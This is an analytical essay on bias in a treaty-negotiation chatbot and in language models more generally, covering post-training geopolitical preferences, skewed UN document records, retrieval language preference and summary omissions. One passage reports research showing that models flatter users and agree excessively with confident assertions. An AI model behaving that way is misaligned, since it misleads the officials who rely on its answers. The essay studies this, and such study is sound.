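Ziegler and colleagues give one example of an answer they think was biased by training. They asked the bot whether equity is a foundational concept for the BBNJ Agreement, and it said yes, adding that the preamble mentions equity as a guiding principle. They call this a weak answer because the word "equity" occurs only once in the treaty, in Article 7. They suspect that GPT was "parroting" its training data, such as the many corporate websites that praise equity and its importance to the company.

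The bot cited the wrong part of the treaty and presented a debatable claim as settled, but it did not invent a principle. The preamble contains closely related language, recognising the importance of contributing to "a just and equitable international economic order" that takes account of the needs of developing states in particular. That phrase goes back to the preamble of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 7 names the principle of equity and the fair and equitable sharing of benefits, and the title of the part on genetic resources also mentions such sharing. A developing country's lawyer could reasonably argue that equity is one of the treaty's foundations.

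The explanation about corporate websites is only a guess. Common Crawl's three most common web domains are two blogging platforms and Wikipedia, though thousands of company sites could still add up to a lot of text. There are at least three other possible explanations. One is that the bot took its answer from the negotiation documents. The rest of the answer describes benefit-sharing proposals and disagreements between delegates, which very likely came from the passages the search supplied, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that some of these documents discuss fairness.

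Another possibility is that the bot tended to say yes. In the published examples, it began its answers to all six yes-or-no questions with "Yes", including the question about warships. The third possibility is post-training. If the people who rated GPT-3.5's answers preferred a positive tone on subjects like equity, the model could have learned that tone from them rather than from the web.

A few simple experiments could narrow down the explanation. Researchers could ask the same question without the documents, then ask whether the freedom of the high seas is a foundational concept. If the bot answered yes to that too, a general tendency to agree would be a better explanation than a specific bias toward equity. To trace the answer to corporate websites, researchers would need a model with public training data, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI.

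It is also unclear whom the answer favours. The answer makes the treaty look fairer than many developing countries think it is, which suits governments that are content with the text. But a developing country's delegate could quote it to argue for a stronger duty to share benefits.

### A test of post-training

Researchers can't separate the two stages of training in GPT-3.5, but they can in some models that anyone can download. The developers of these models release both a base model, which has only had pre-training, and a chat model made from it by post-training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven such pairs from seven developers in China, the United States and France.

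The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second's airspace, and the second shoots it down. The first blames a navigation error, while the second calls the intrusion deliberate. The researchers filled in the names with the 28 possible pairs from eight countries (Australia, Canada, China, France, Indonesia, Japan, the United States and Venezuela) and ran the test in English, French and Chinese. They asked the model which country, A or B, had acted more justifiably, and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. They averaged the results over both orders of the names to cancel out any habit of choosing the first option.

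They also asked which country had acted less justifiably. A model that really favours China should choose China for the first question and the other country for the second. In 31 of the 79 scenarios, the answers reversed this way for at least 70% of model-language combinations, and the main results use only those 31. A 50% threshold would have kept 75 scenarios, with effects in the same direction.

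The paper reports preferences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a model picks one country over another. Zero is neutral, and a positive score here favours China. Raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the score turns it back into odds. For Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, the calculation is:

base model: *e*^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86

chat model: *e*^(2.91) ≈ 18.4

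Odds of 0.86 to 1 correspond to a 46% chance of picking China, which is not significantly different from an even chance. Odds of 18.4 to 1 correspond to 95%. Post-training therefore multiplied the odds by about 21. (The paper's abstract describes this as an 18-fold shift, but 18 is the final odds, not the increase.)

The scores for all seven chat models, in English, show how much they differ.

| Chat model | Developer | Shift in post-training | China score | Approximate odds |
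|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba, China | Towards China | +2.91 | 18 to 1 for China |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan, China | Towards China | +0.17 | 1.2 to 1 for China |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu, China | Towards China | −0.10 | 1.1 to 1 against |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI, China | Away from China | −0.72 | 2 to 1 against |
| LLaMA 3 | Meta, US | Away from China | −0.96 | 2.6 to 1 against |
| Gemma 4 | Google, US | Away from China | −1.01 | 2.7 to 1 against |
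| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI, France | Away from China | −2.77 | 16 to 1 against |

Six of the seven models, all but Yi, shifted in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's country or region. Seven models are too few to rule out chance. If each shift were a coin toss, at least six would go the same way in 16 of the 128 possible sequences, which gives the paper's *p*-value of 0.125. A second test, which also accounts for the size of the shifts, gives 0.032. GLM may not belong in the group, because its base model behaves as if it had already had some post-training. Without it, the count is five out of six, and the coin-toss *p*-value rises to about 0.22.

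### The effect of the prompt's language

Mistral was the only French model in the test. Its score for France was −1.46 when the prompt was in English, or odds of about 4 to 1 against, and +0.45 when the prompt was in French, or about 1.6 to 1 in favour. Bladon and Bent treat this as an example of a language bringing out a preference for the developer's own country. It is the largest shift of its kind in the study. However, in their table, five other chat models also have positive scores for France under French prompts, and Google's Gemma, at +0.57, scored higher than Mistral. Prompting in French may simply raise France's score in most models.

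The size of Mistral's shift is also uncertain, because in English the model gave only 9% of its probability to the letters A and B, compared with 60% in French. The English score is therefore based on a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of what the model might have written.

When prompted in Chinese, five of the seven chat models became more favourable to China, but Qwen and Baichuan became less favourable. The base models also shifted somewhat in Chinese, and the chat models' shifts were not significantly larger (*p* = 0.66). When prompted in French, all four Chinese models became less favourable to China. A language model translated the scenarios, so some of these differences could come from the translation.

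### How far the result supports the headline

The paper's title claims that geopolitical bias comes from humans, not data. The Qwen result is good evidence that post-training can create a strong preference. The base model put nearly all of its probability on A and B, so it could clearly answer the question, and it was close to neutral. Adding or removing an introductory sentence about both sides having valid perspectives made little difference. The preference also does not depend only on facts about real countries. With invented names, Qwen favoured "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least, while Mistral favoured Bretherland most.

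However, a base model can have preferences that this test does not detect. Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the two letters, so its score is almost no evidence of which country it would favour in ordinary text. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may sometimes make an existing preference measurable instead of creating it. They also can't say which part of post-training was responsible, or whether any developer intended the result. A company that trained its model only to be more helpful could have accidentally changed how it treats countries.

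The preference was much weaker in written answers. When the researchers asked each chat model to explain its reasoning before choosing, Qwen picked China only about half the time. It tended to choose option B, whichever country that was, although its underlying probabilities still favoured China by about 2.3 to 1. An official who read all of Qwen's verdicts would have seen almost no preference. Mistral chose the other country over China in roughly three-quarters of its answers, and Gemma did so in roughly seven-tenths.

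All the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. Much larger models, like those delegates now use, may behave differently.

### What the test shows about developing countries

The test measures attitudes to China, which is a poor substitute for attitudes to developing countries. China negotiates alongside them at the UN, but it has far more money and expertise than most of them. The only other developing countries in the test are Indonesia and Venezuela, so it includes no African state, small island state or least developed country.

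The results for Indonesia and Venezuela don't suggest a simple preference for rich countries. Qwen favoured China over the United States by about 77 to 1, but over Indonesia by only about 2 to 1 and over Venezuela by 3 to 1. Baichuan slightly favoured Western countries over China, and favoured China only over Indonesia and Venezuela. The three Western models' bias against China was weakest when the other country was the United States and among the strongest when it was Indonesia. Bladon and Bent add that these models generally favour the Global South countries in the test.

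Deciding who was right to shoot down an aircraft is also very different from explaining a proposal on benefit-sharing. Tests in which models vote on UN resolutions are closer to what delegates do. This study adds a reason to examine the finished chat model, because a neutral base model does not guarantee a neutral assistant.

### Different causes need different remedies

If models lack knowledge about developing countries, developers could include more of those countries' official documents in pre-training, in a form that models learn from easily. Training a model on a country's languages does not seem to be enough. Afolabi and colleagues tested two small models adapted for African languages, which scored only 11% and 15% on the Nigerian questions in English. They recommend having models retrieve facts from authoritative tables. A delegation can do something similar without a developer's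 help by giving a model the delegation's own submissions and statistics.

Retrieval may not work equally well for all countries, though. When Böckling and colleagues let their nine models search a geographic database, accuracy rose for all of them, but four were still more accurate on high-income regions than on low-income ones, while the other five were more accurate on low-income regions. The outcome depends on what the collection contains and how well the model searches it.

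A preference acquired in post-training needs a different remedy, because a model can have all the right documents and still favour one side. Developers would have to change the example answers and the ratings, then compare the model before and after. Users have less control. When Bladon and Bent asked Qwen who had acted more justifiably, telling it to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the odds in favour of China from about 22:1 to 4:1. A delegation could put the same question to models from different countries and look for disagreements, but this would not reveal a preference that all the models share.

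## Whose positions the negotiation documents record

Even a model that isn't itself biased toward any country can give skewed answers if it repeats what a skewed set of documents says. Ziegler and colleagues think this happened when they asked the bot whether the high seas treaty gives priority to benefit-sharing. They argue that developed countries produce more of the written record, and that many developing countries' positions are poorly documented or exist only in other languages. They add that official documents are written in diplomatic language that praises the agreement and leaves out the disagreements behind it.

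They did not count any documents to support this argument, but the UN has published lists of who submitted which documents, and these can be used to test part of it.

### Three answers about benefit-sharing

The first version of the question was whether the treaty had prioritised access and benefit-sharing. The bot said yes, citing the committee on the subject, the guidelines the committee will propose and the reports it will write. The treaty does provide for all of these, but a committee is weak evidence of priority, since the treaty also sets up committees on finance, capacity-building and compliance.

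The second version was the same question "from the perspective of developing countries". The bot again answered yes, "particularly for developing countries", and listed provisions on fair sharing, training, technology and easier access to funds. Its answer describes what the treaty offers developing countries instead of what they think of it, and includes no objection from any of them.

In the third version, Ziegler and colleagues named a group, asking what the Pacific small island developing states had suggested on benefit-sharing, and why. This time the bot described demands for a "more comprehensive and ambitious" system, funding based on need, simpler procedures for getting it, and preferential treatment from international organisations. Ziegler and colleagues take this as a sign that increasingly specific questions can lead the bot towards views that are less well represented.

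The third answer may be less of an improvement than it looks. The second answer lists simplified approval of funding and "enhanced readiness of support" as treaty provisions, while the third uses nearly the same phrases to describe what the Pacific islands asked for. The islands may have asked for these provisions and won them, or the bot may have attributed treaty text about developing countries in general to the islands because the question named them. The third answer also gives almost none of the reasoning that the question asked for, and nothing on what a company should pay if it sells a drug made from a deep-sea microbe. An official in Fiji would have to check each supposed demand against a real submission.

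Ziegler and colleagues attribute the first two answers to the celebratory tone of UN documents. The bot's design probably contributed too. It was told to assume that questions referred to the final draft, which favours the treaty's provisions over proposals that failed. The search probably favours them as well, because the passages most similar to a question about "access and benefit sharing" in "the treaty" are likely to be treaty articles, while a complaint that a payment rate is too low might use none of those words.

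### Who wrote the proposals

The bot's collection included delegates' written proposals. The UN's *Textual proposals* (2022) has 229 entries for the August 2022 session. Developed states, alone or together, submitted 108 of them, and developing states and their blocs submitted 81 (counting Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as developing). The rest came from mixed groups of states, small working groups and non-governmental organisations. On genetic resources, developed states submitted 19 entries and developing states submitted 10.

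The United States submitted 40 entries by itself. Among developing countries, Nicaragua submitted 18, the United Arab Emirates nine, Singapore seven and China six. All other developing countries and their blocs together submitted 41, one more than the United States.

The balance changed when the session resumed in February 2023. The UN's *Textual proposals and outcomes* (2023) has 32 entries from developing states and blocs and 17 from developed states. Later documents also contain more from developing states than from developed ones. The UN's *Compilation of statements made by delegations* (2023), from the meeting that adopted the treaty, contains statements from 48 individual developing states and 14 developed ones. For a preparatory session in April 2025, the UN (2025) lists 58 entries from developing states and blocs and 15 from developed ones.

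| Documents | Developing states and blocs | Developed states |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals, August 2022 | 81 | 108 |
| Proposals, February and March 2023 | 32 | 17 |
| Statements by individual states at adoption, June 2023 | 48 | 14 |
| Written input, April 2025 | 58 | 15 |

The claim that richer states write more therefore holds for August 2022 but for none of the later meetings. The bot's collection covered both rounds of proposals, which together contain 125 entries from developed states and 113 from developing states, a nearly even split. Developed states had a clearer lead on genetic resources, the subject of the three questions, with 25 entries to 15.

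These counts are crude because the entries vary greatly in length. In February 2023, the least developed and landlocked developing countries put changes to 25 provisions into a single entry, while the United States had often submitted several entries on the same part of the treaty on the same day. Headings can also leave out some of the countries that wrote an entry. In August 2022, 23 entries recorded the outcome of a small working group, and 15 of these named only developed states, such as "Norway – outcome of small group discussions". A model given only that heading could attribute a compromise written by several countries to Norway alone.

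The entries were also unevenly spread among developing countries, which the totals don't show. In April 2025, the Caribbean Community had 15 entries, more than the European Union's 12, while the African Group had none. African states may have relied on the joint statements of the Group of 77 and China, or their own statements may be in another UN database that the page refers to. The African Group does appear in the UN (2025) list for the next session, in August. Still, a chatbot that searched only the April page would find a lot about Caribbean views but nothing under the African Group's name.

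Proposals and statements are only part of what countries write. Ziegler and colleagues also mention research papers and media articles, where developed countries probably have a much larger lead. A tool that searches the open web would draw on these papers and articles too.

### How a search turns numbers into answers

An invented example shows how unequal numbers of documents could affect an answer. Suppose a prompt has room for 20 passages, and a collection contains 400 passages that are equally relevant to the question. Developed states wrote 300 of them and developing states wrote 100. If the search takes no account of who wrote a passage, the expected number from developing states is:

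20 × 100 / 400 = 5

Of the 20 passages the search retrieved for the model, an average of 15 would come from developed states and 5 from developing states, though the split would vary from question to question. A model that summarised these passages perfectly would give developed states' views three times as much space, even though neither the search nor the model was biased towards them.

The search can miss a small group's passages entirely. Suppose four of the 400 passages came from Pacific islands. If the search in effect picked 20 at random, it would leave out all four about 81% of the time. Naming the islands in the question makes their passages more relevant than the others, which may be why the bot's third answer had more detail. But users can only do this if they already know whose views are missing.

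The real proposals on genetic resources were less lopsided than this. If each entry supplied the same number of relevant passages, a ratio of 25 to 15 would fill the 20 places with about 12 or 13 passages from developed states and seven or eight from developing ones. A software developer could also reserve some of the places for each group.

Negotiating blocs make the comparison harder, because a joint statement counts as one document however many states support it. On 20 August 2022, the African Group, the Caribbean Community, a group of Latin American countries and the Pacific islands made a joint proposal on genetic resources. The African and Caribbean groups alone include 68 countries, but the proposal is one entry in the UN's list. Monaco had three entries of its own on protected areas.

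The European Union's 22 entries also represented 27 countries, so joint statements don't always put developing countries at a disadvantage. If the search finds one clear joint proposal, the model can explain the position well without 68 separate documents. But the search may miss a single document, or the model may treat an argument that appears ten times as more widely shared than one that appears once.

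A joint document can also fail to show what one member wanted. Neither list of proposals includes one on genetic resources that the Pacific islands submitted alone. They joined the proposal of the four blocs, and Fiji submitted another on their behalf, jointly with Australia, the Maldives, New Zealand and Norway. Any separate position the islands had would have to come from their statements or from reports of the meetings. The bot had some of both, but the proposals may not have contained a precise answer to a question about "their" suggestions.

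### Positions in other languages

Ziegler and colleagues write that some developing countries' positions are "simply not translated into English", but they don't say how many. This can happen when the UN circulates statements only in the languages in which delegations submitted them, as it did for the adoption meeting, where those languages were Arabic, English, French and Spanish. Delegations that want English-speaking readers sometimes have to arrange the translation themselves. El Salvador's statement in the April 2025 list, for example, carries the note "courtesy translation in English".

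Language affects developing countries unequally. Most Pacific and Caribbean island states submit documents in English, while many countries in Latin America, North Africa and West Africa work in other languages. The Group of 77 and China submitted a statement in English at the adoption meeting, as did the African Group. English readers could therefore read each group's joint position, but they would miss anything a member added in Spanish or French.

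Putting the original texts into the collection may not be enough. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, a 2025 paper on language preference, warns that these systems can overlook relevant documents in languages with less training text. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.)

*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) measures this preference by translating documents in other languages into the language of the question and checking how far they rise in a search program's ranking. Since the content stays the same, a large rise means the document's original language had lowered its rank. English documents had almost the highest possible preference scores, often higher than those of documents in the question's own language. The paper later corrects these raw scores, so they may overstate the preference.

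A model may also favour English after the search, when it chooses which documents to cite. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) tests this by giving models one relevant document and one irrelevant one. Compared with when both documents were in English, models generally cited less accurately when only the irrelevant one was in English, and more accurately when only the relevant one was. Models were therefore more likely to cite a document if it was in English, whether or not it was relevant.

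None of these papers tested treaty documents. A preference for English would also affect a French or Japanese submission. Language is probably the easiest problem in this section to fix. Current models translate French, Spanish and Arabic well, so a developer can translate every document into English before building the search. A user could also ask the question in Spanish.

### Closed rooms and polite words

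Translating the negotiation documents can't recover an objection that nobody wrote down. IDDRI's *Bringing the ship to shore*, about the August 2022 session, describes delegates meeting in small groups, in private consultations with the conference president, and in "informal informals", which are confidential meetings open only to registered participants.

Some records of these meetings are public. The UN's *Informal documents* (2022) includes oral reports for 19, 23 and 26 August by the facilitator of the discussions on genetic resources. According to the UN's official report of the session, the facilitator was Janine Elizabeth Coye-Felson of Belize, a developing country. But a facilitator has to report the whole group's progress, and three reports in two weeks can't contain every objection.

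Researchers have recorded some of what the official documents leave out. Seven members of MARIPOLDATA, a project led by the political scientist Alice Vadrot, observed the treaty conference and took notes on who said what. In *Contested Waters*, Sander (2025) found 98 statements mentioning common heritage in the notes from later sessions. *Who owns marine biodiversity?*, by Vadrot and two colleagues, had already followed the same dispute through the first three sessions. As the talks went on, however, more meetings took place "behind closed doors", where observers were not allowed. The notes also identify some states only by number, so a chatbot with access to the notes could repeat an argument without being able to tell users which country had made it.

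Other outsiders had trouble following the talks too. One Ocean Hub's *Advancing participation in the conservation & sustainable use of marine biodiversity* describes civil society's access to information as below the standard of other environmental negotiations. Early-career ocean professionals who attended the fifth session wrote in Ocean Voices' *A path towards equity and fair opportunities* that delegations from developed states "dominated the negotiations". This is an impression, but official reports rarely include such remarks.

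Secrecy hides the objections of rich and poor countries alike. It would cause bias only if rich countries had better ways of getting their side onto the record afterwards, through their ministries, universities and newspapers. Ziegler and colleagues believe they do, which is plausible because researchers from rich countries dominate the literature on these talks. Nobody has measured how many of each side's objections are missing from the record because of secrecy.

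Even when delegates record a disagreement, they may use euphemisms. Ziegler and colleagues explain that UN etiquette discourages open complaints, so parties write that they had "very rich discussions" or "robust exchanges" when they mean that they disagreed. The researchers say that GPT has trouble interpreting such phrases. However, none of the bot's published answers misreads one, and current models can probably explain what "robust exchanges" means. A harder problem is that the phrase leaves out who disagreed and why, so a model can't get that information from it even by interpreting it correctly.

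The spoken record is growing. The UN (2026) has a transcript page for a plenary of almost three hours in March 2026, at which delegates reported back on parallel meetings. Transcripts like this could help a small delegation that had to miss those meetings, but they would cover only what people said in the plenary, not the arguments in the meetings themselves.

### Official celebration

A finished treaty doesn't list the demands that failed, and its article titles can make it sound more generous than its critics think it is. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the bot was influenced by ceremonial language, such as the phrase "fair and equitable sharing of benefits" in the title of the part on genetic resources. They write that whether the treaty achieves this is disputed.

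They also say that most negotiators from developing countries would disagree with the bot's "yes". But at the adoption meeting, Cuba, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called the treaty "first and foremost a victory of developing countries". It credited the group with the principle of common heritage and with "a truly balanced model of benefit sharing", which it said the draft had lacked before the fifth session.

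This statement is strong evidence that rich countries and UN officials were not the only ones who celebrated the result. It is limited evidence of what developing countries really thought. A coalition's leader has good reason to claim success at a ceremony, and more than 130 governments are unlikely to have agreed on every word. A government can also call a compromise balanced and still think that benefit-sharing deserved higher priority. But Ziegler and colleagues cite no statement or interview for their view of what most negotiators thought, so the bot's "yes" is not clearly wrong, though it is incomplete because it leaves out the dispute.

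Diplomats are not always polite, and in the same speech Cuba described "immense pressures" on developing countries and a "tough position shown by our partners". Other public documents also recorded the disagreement openly. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–26 August 2022* (2022) states that delegates could not reach consensus, and the bot's collection included reports of this kind. IDDRI describes competing proposals for a flat access fee and for payments similar to royalties, and adds that developing states still felt "further concessions are warranted".

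The bot could therefore have mentioned a dispute over benefit-sharing using the documents it had. Its answer on equity, described earlier, did say that developing and developed countries had "diverging opinions" on the matter. Missing information in the documents cannot fully explain the gap in the first two answers.

### The Global Environment Facility

Ziegler and colleagues particularly criticize a sentence in the second answer, where the bot said that the GEF had set aside money to help countries ratify and carry out the treaty. They call this a "congratulatory reference" and expand the initials as "Global Economic Fund". GEF actually stands for Global Environment Facility, a fund that pays for environmental projects in developing countries and is part of the treaty's financial arrangements.

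The wrong name doesn't affect their argument that the bot left out important context. They write that the GEF is highly controversial among developing countries because its money comes with many difficult conditions, and that many of these problems are undocumented. In the April 2025 list, all five entries on arrangements with the GEF came from developing-country blocs: one each from the Group of 77 and China, the Alliance of Small Island States and the Caribbean Community, and two from the Pacific islands. The titles don't show whether these blocs criticised the GEF, but by then they had put their views on it in writing.

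Ziegler and colleagues also claim, without giving a source, that each country can get only one GEF grant, whether for this treaty or something else. That would make the money useless to most developing countries for work on this treaty. As worded, the claim is doubtful, because the GEF has funded more than one project in many countries. They may have meant a limit within a particular programme. A delegate should check the current rules before repeating the claim in a meeting.

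People who have worked with small delegations may know about real obstacles that no chatbot can find because nobody has written them down. But without a written record, other people can't easily check these obstacles either, so adding them to a tool as facts could replace omissions with false claims.

### What summaries leave out

Officials who have no time to read the statements may ask a model to summarise them, and this can remove more voices. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested five models on 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. After a model summarised a debate, they asked a second model to work out from the summary alone what each speaker had said, then compared the result with the original speech. Speakers received a low score if the summary left them out or attributed their views to someone else.

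Speakers in the middle of a debate often did badly. The researchers fitted a curve to the scores of each model, where *x* is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end). For Claude Sonnet 4, the predicted score halfway through is:

−0.174 − 4.410 × 0.5 + 3.311 × 0.5² ≈ −1.551

1 / (1 + *e*^1.551) ≈ 0.17

The second line converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a more faithful account. The same calculation, using the paper's figures, gives these predictions for the other models.

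| Model | Start of debate | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

GPT-5 treated speakers most evenly. The two smallest models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, ignored many mid-debate speakers entirely. Telling the models to give everyone equal attention did not significantly change the effect of speaking order. Cunningham and colleagues got better results by having the models summarise each speech separately, then combine the positions, issues, arguments and proposals in stages.

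Speaking order would not necessarily favour rich countries in treaty talks. The statements from the adoption meeting begin with the blocs, led by the Group of 77 and China, followed by individual states in alphabetical order. A model that neglected the middle of the roughly 130 pages might miss Kiribati's statement, which starts on page 63, but it might also miss Japan's, on page 60. The omission would probably hurt Kiribati more, because much less is written about it elsewhere.

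The parliamentary study also found that summaries represented speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Translation alone may therefore not solve the problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that some meaning may have been lost before the models saw the text, because the Parliament often translates through a third language. This finding is less certain than the one on speaking order, because the sample had few speeches in the rarest languages and the program that scored the summaries handles those languages less well.

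Summaries can also leave out minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test in which models summarized 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. Every model's summaries were less representative of participants who said they held a minority opinion than of other participants. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work in which summaries suppressed minority views despite being similar in overall meaning to other summaries.

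Developing countries are a majority at the UN, so these results don't mean that a summary will omit their common position. The greater risk is to smaller groups among them, such as landlocked states, whose demands may differ from those of island states. A summary could accurately report that developing countries want more funding and still leave out what Nepal or Paraguay asked for.

People who write summaries also leave countries unnamed, even when they want to help them. South Centre's report on the August 2025 preparatory session concentrates on what developing countries said. But after describing Iran's objections to online meetings, it adds only: "Many other developing state parties expressed same concerns." A model with only this report could not identify those states.

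## How the wording and language of a question change the answer

The wording of a delegate's question about a treaty can determine what the answer contains. In one of two questions about environmental impact assessment, Ziegler and colleagues called the treaty's process "a failure of the UN to protect developing countries" and asked the bot to explain its shortcomings. The bot replied that this was "not accurate" and listed what the draft does for developing countries, such as helping them build the capacity to carry out assessments. It acknowledged that there "may be differing views" but named no shortcomings.

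When asked instead what criticisms developing countries have of the process, the bot gave three. Assessments could burden states with little money or expertise, and the rules might not suit those states' particular vulnerabilities. Some states also objected to "internationalization", meaning that an expert committee would make decisions they wanted to leave to the state concerned.

Ziegler and colleagues call these "polar opposite answers" to substantially the same question. The phrase is a little too strong, because a process can be defensible and still have critics. But an official who used the hostile wording to find out the objections would have learned none of them. The last criticism is out of date, because the adopted treaty leaves the decision with the state responsible for the activity.

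### Why the answers differed

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the search may have found different passages for each question, or that the model may have responded defensively to a confrontational tone, as some chatbots were known to do. A third possibility is that the model supplied criticisms because the request presupposed that they existed. One of the questions about benefit-sharing also began "From the perspective of developing countries" but produced no criticism, which suggests that the word "criticisms" mattered more than the perspective.

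The two answers seem to come from different passages. The answer defending the treaty resembles the treaty's articles on capacity-building, which share several words with a question about protecting developing countries. The answer listing criticisms uses negotiators' shorthand, such as "IFBs" for existing instruments, frameworks and bodies, which is more typical of meeting reports and proposals. Readers can't confirm this because the paper doesn't print the passages for these two questions.

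Search programs can react to the attitude in a question as well as its subject. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested six of them on about 17,000 American news articles, with equal numbers from the left and the right on each story. They used a language model to write 3,723 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair concerned the same story and the same aspect of it, but one had a left-leaning slant and the other a right-leaning slant. The team then scored the top ten articles for each question:

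lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

A set of ten articles with six from the right, three from the left and one from the centre would score +0.3. In all six programs, right-leaning questions brought up more right-leaning articles than the matching left-leaning questions did. The gap was about twice as large for an OpenAI model, newer than the one the bot used, as for the four open models tested.

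On this evidence, a hostile question about the treaty should retrieve more hostile passages, which makes it harder to explain by retrieval alone why the bot defends the treaty. However, a search can only find criticism that the documents contain, and UN papers take sides less openly than news articles.

Tang and colleagues also found that the programs ranked correct answers to health questions lower when the questions were in African American Language than in mainstream American English. They didn't test Nigerian or Fijian English, where a similar problem could arise.

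Models also agree too readily more often when users assert something than when they ask a question, which complicates the explanation based on tone. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote 40 debatable questions and turned each into ten matching statements, some plain and others beginning with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced". Two models graded the answers of three chat models for flattery and excessive agreement. Answers to questions showed almost none, while answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, and the score rose with the user's certainty. Having a model rewrite the statement as a question before answering reduced the problem more than telling it not to flatter the user.

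The bot did the reverse, saying "Yes" to every yes-or-no question in the published examples and then rejecting a firm assertion. One reason may be that it was instructed to answer from the documents it received, none of which called the process a failure. Dubois and colleagues used everyday subjects such as hobbies and health, and gave the models no documents. But wording still affects answers when models have documents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested health questions and found that models with retrieved evidence were right most often when the question leaned towards the correct answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it leaned towards the wrong answer.

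### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could start by saving the passages the search finds for each question, then swapping them. If the hostile question produced a list of criticisms once it had the other question's passages, retrieval would be the main cause. If the bot still defended the treaty, the wording itself would be responsible.

They could then keep the passages fixed and change one feature of the hostile question at a time.

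| New wording | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The process does not fully protect developing countries. Please explain its shortcomings. | Whether a softer tone is enough |
| Why has the UN failed developing countries so badly on impact assessment? | Whether a harsh question gets a different answer from a harsh statement |
| What are the shortcomings of the process? | Whether the bot lists faults when nobody claims that the UN failed |
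| What do developing countries think of the process? | Whether the bot mentions criticism without a request for it |

The researchers would need to ask each version of the question perhaps 20 times, because the bot's answers can vary. To test for bias, they would also have to ask the same questions about developed countries. If the bot defended the treaty just as firmly against those countries' complaints, it would be oversensitive to wording but even-handed.

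### Instructions the user doesn't see

The instructions in the bot's template may also have shaped its answers. The role of "helpful policy analyst", for example, may encourage explanation more than criticism. A designer who told the model to act as legal adviser to a small island state might get a different answer from the same passages. Ziegler and colleagues didn't try other roles, but they note that a designer could use the template to steer the model deliberately.

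*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes the layers of instructions in commercial chatbots. The company that made the model writes standing instructions, called a system prompt. A company that builds a product on the model can add its own, and the user's question comes last. Most of these parties see only what they wrote. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow its maker first, then the product's developer, then the user, an order that OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls a "chain of command". A delegate therefore can't always overrule a hidden instruction by typing a different one.

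Neumann and colleagues tested whether the position of information in a prompt matters. They had six commercial models describe 50 groups of people, defined by characteristics such as religion, health or union membership, and told the models who the audience was. All six showed more bias in their descriptions when this information was in the system prompt than in the user's message. The groups were not countries, but a treaty tool's system prompt could easily include a line such as "The user represents a least developed country", which could have effects that neither the tool's designer nor the delegate expects.

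Some companies publish the instructions they give their models. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains those used in its own apps from 1 September. They tell the model to explain things with "a high-level summary unless an in-depth one is specifically requested", and to answer legal questions with facts instead of confident recommendations. Although these rules apply to every country, a cautious legal answer is less of a problem for a delegation with its own lawyers than for an official who has none and may have nobody else to ask.

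Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes further instructions on political neutrality. They are meant to make answers cover different political viewpoints in equal depth, but this doesn't guarantee equal coverage of the European Union's and the African Group's positions. Ziegler and colleagues warn that safety measures can also backfire. In their example, filters meant to remove offensive text from training data removed a disproportionate amount of material about minority groups. They give no example from treaty talks.

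Hidden instructions also make tests harder to interpret. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that users may mistake the effects of a system prompt for fixed traits of the model. It also shows that xAI repeatedly updated the instructions for its Grok chatbot within one week. A delegation that tested a chatbot in March could get different answers from the same model in April.

### Telling an opinion from a habit of agreeing

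A model that agrees with most statements can look biased simply because of how a test words them. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, designed a test that avoids this. A June 2026 revision covers 11 recent models and seven subjects on which China and the United States compete, in English and Mandarin. Every statement also appears in a reversed version. For example, one statement says that an American promise to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and another says the opposite. The researchers collected 19,712 answers and scored them from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States).

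Suppose agreeing with the Taiwan statement is worth +1. Agreeing with its twin is then worth −1, and disagreeing with the twin is worth +1. The net score is the average of the two:

agrees with both: (1 − 1) / 2 = 0

agrees with the statement, disagrees with its twin: (1 + 1) / 2 = 1

Mistral's model agreed more readily than any other, but its net score was +0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Alibaba's Qwen scored −0.73, a clear lean towards China. The paper also describes the two models as equally prone to agree, which is hard to reconcile with Mistral's model agreeing most readily. The paper's measure of this tendency seems to average over subjects on which agreement counts in opposite directions, so much of the agreement cancels out. This problem doesn't affect the net scores.

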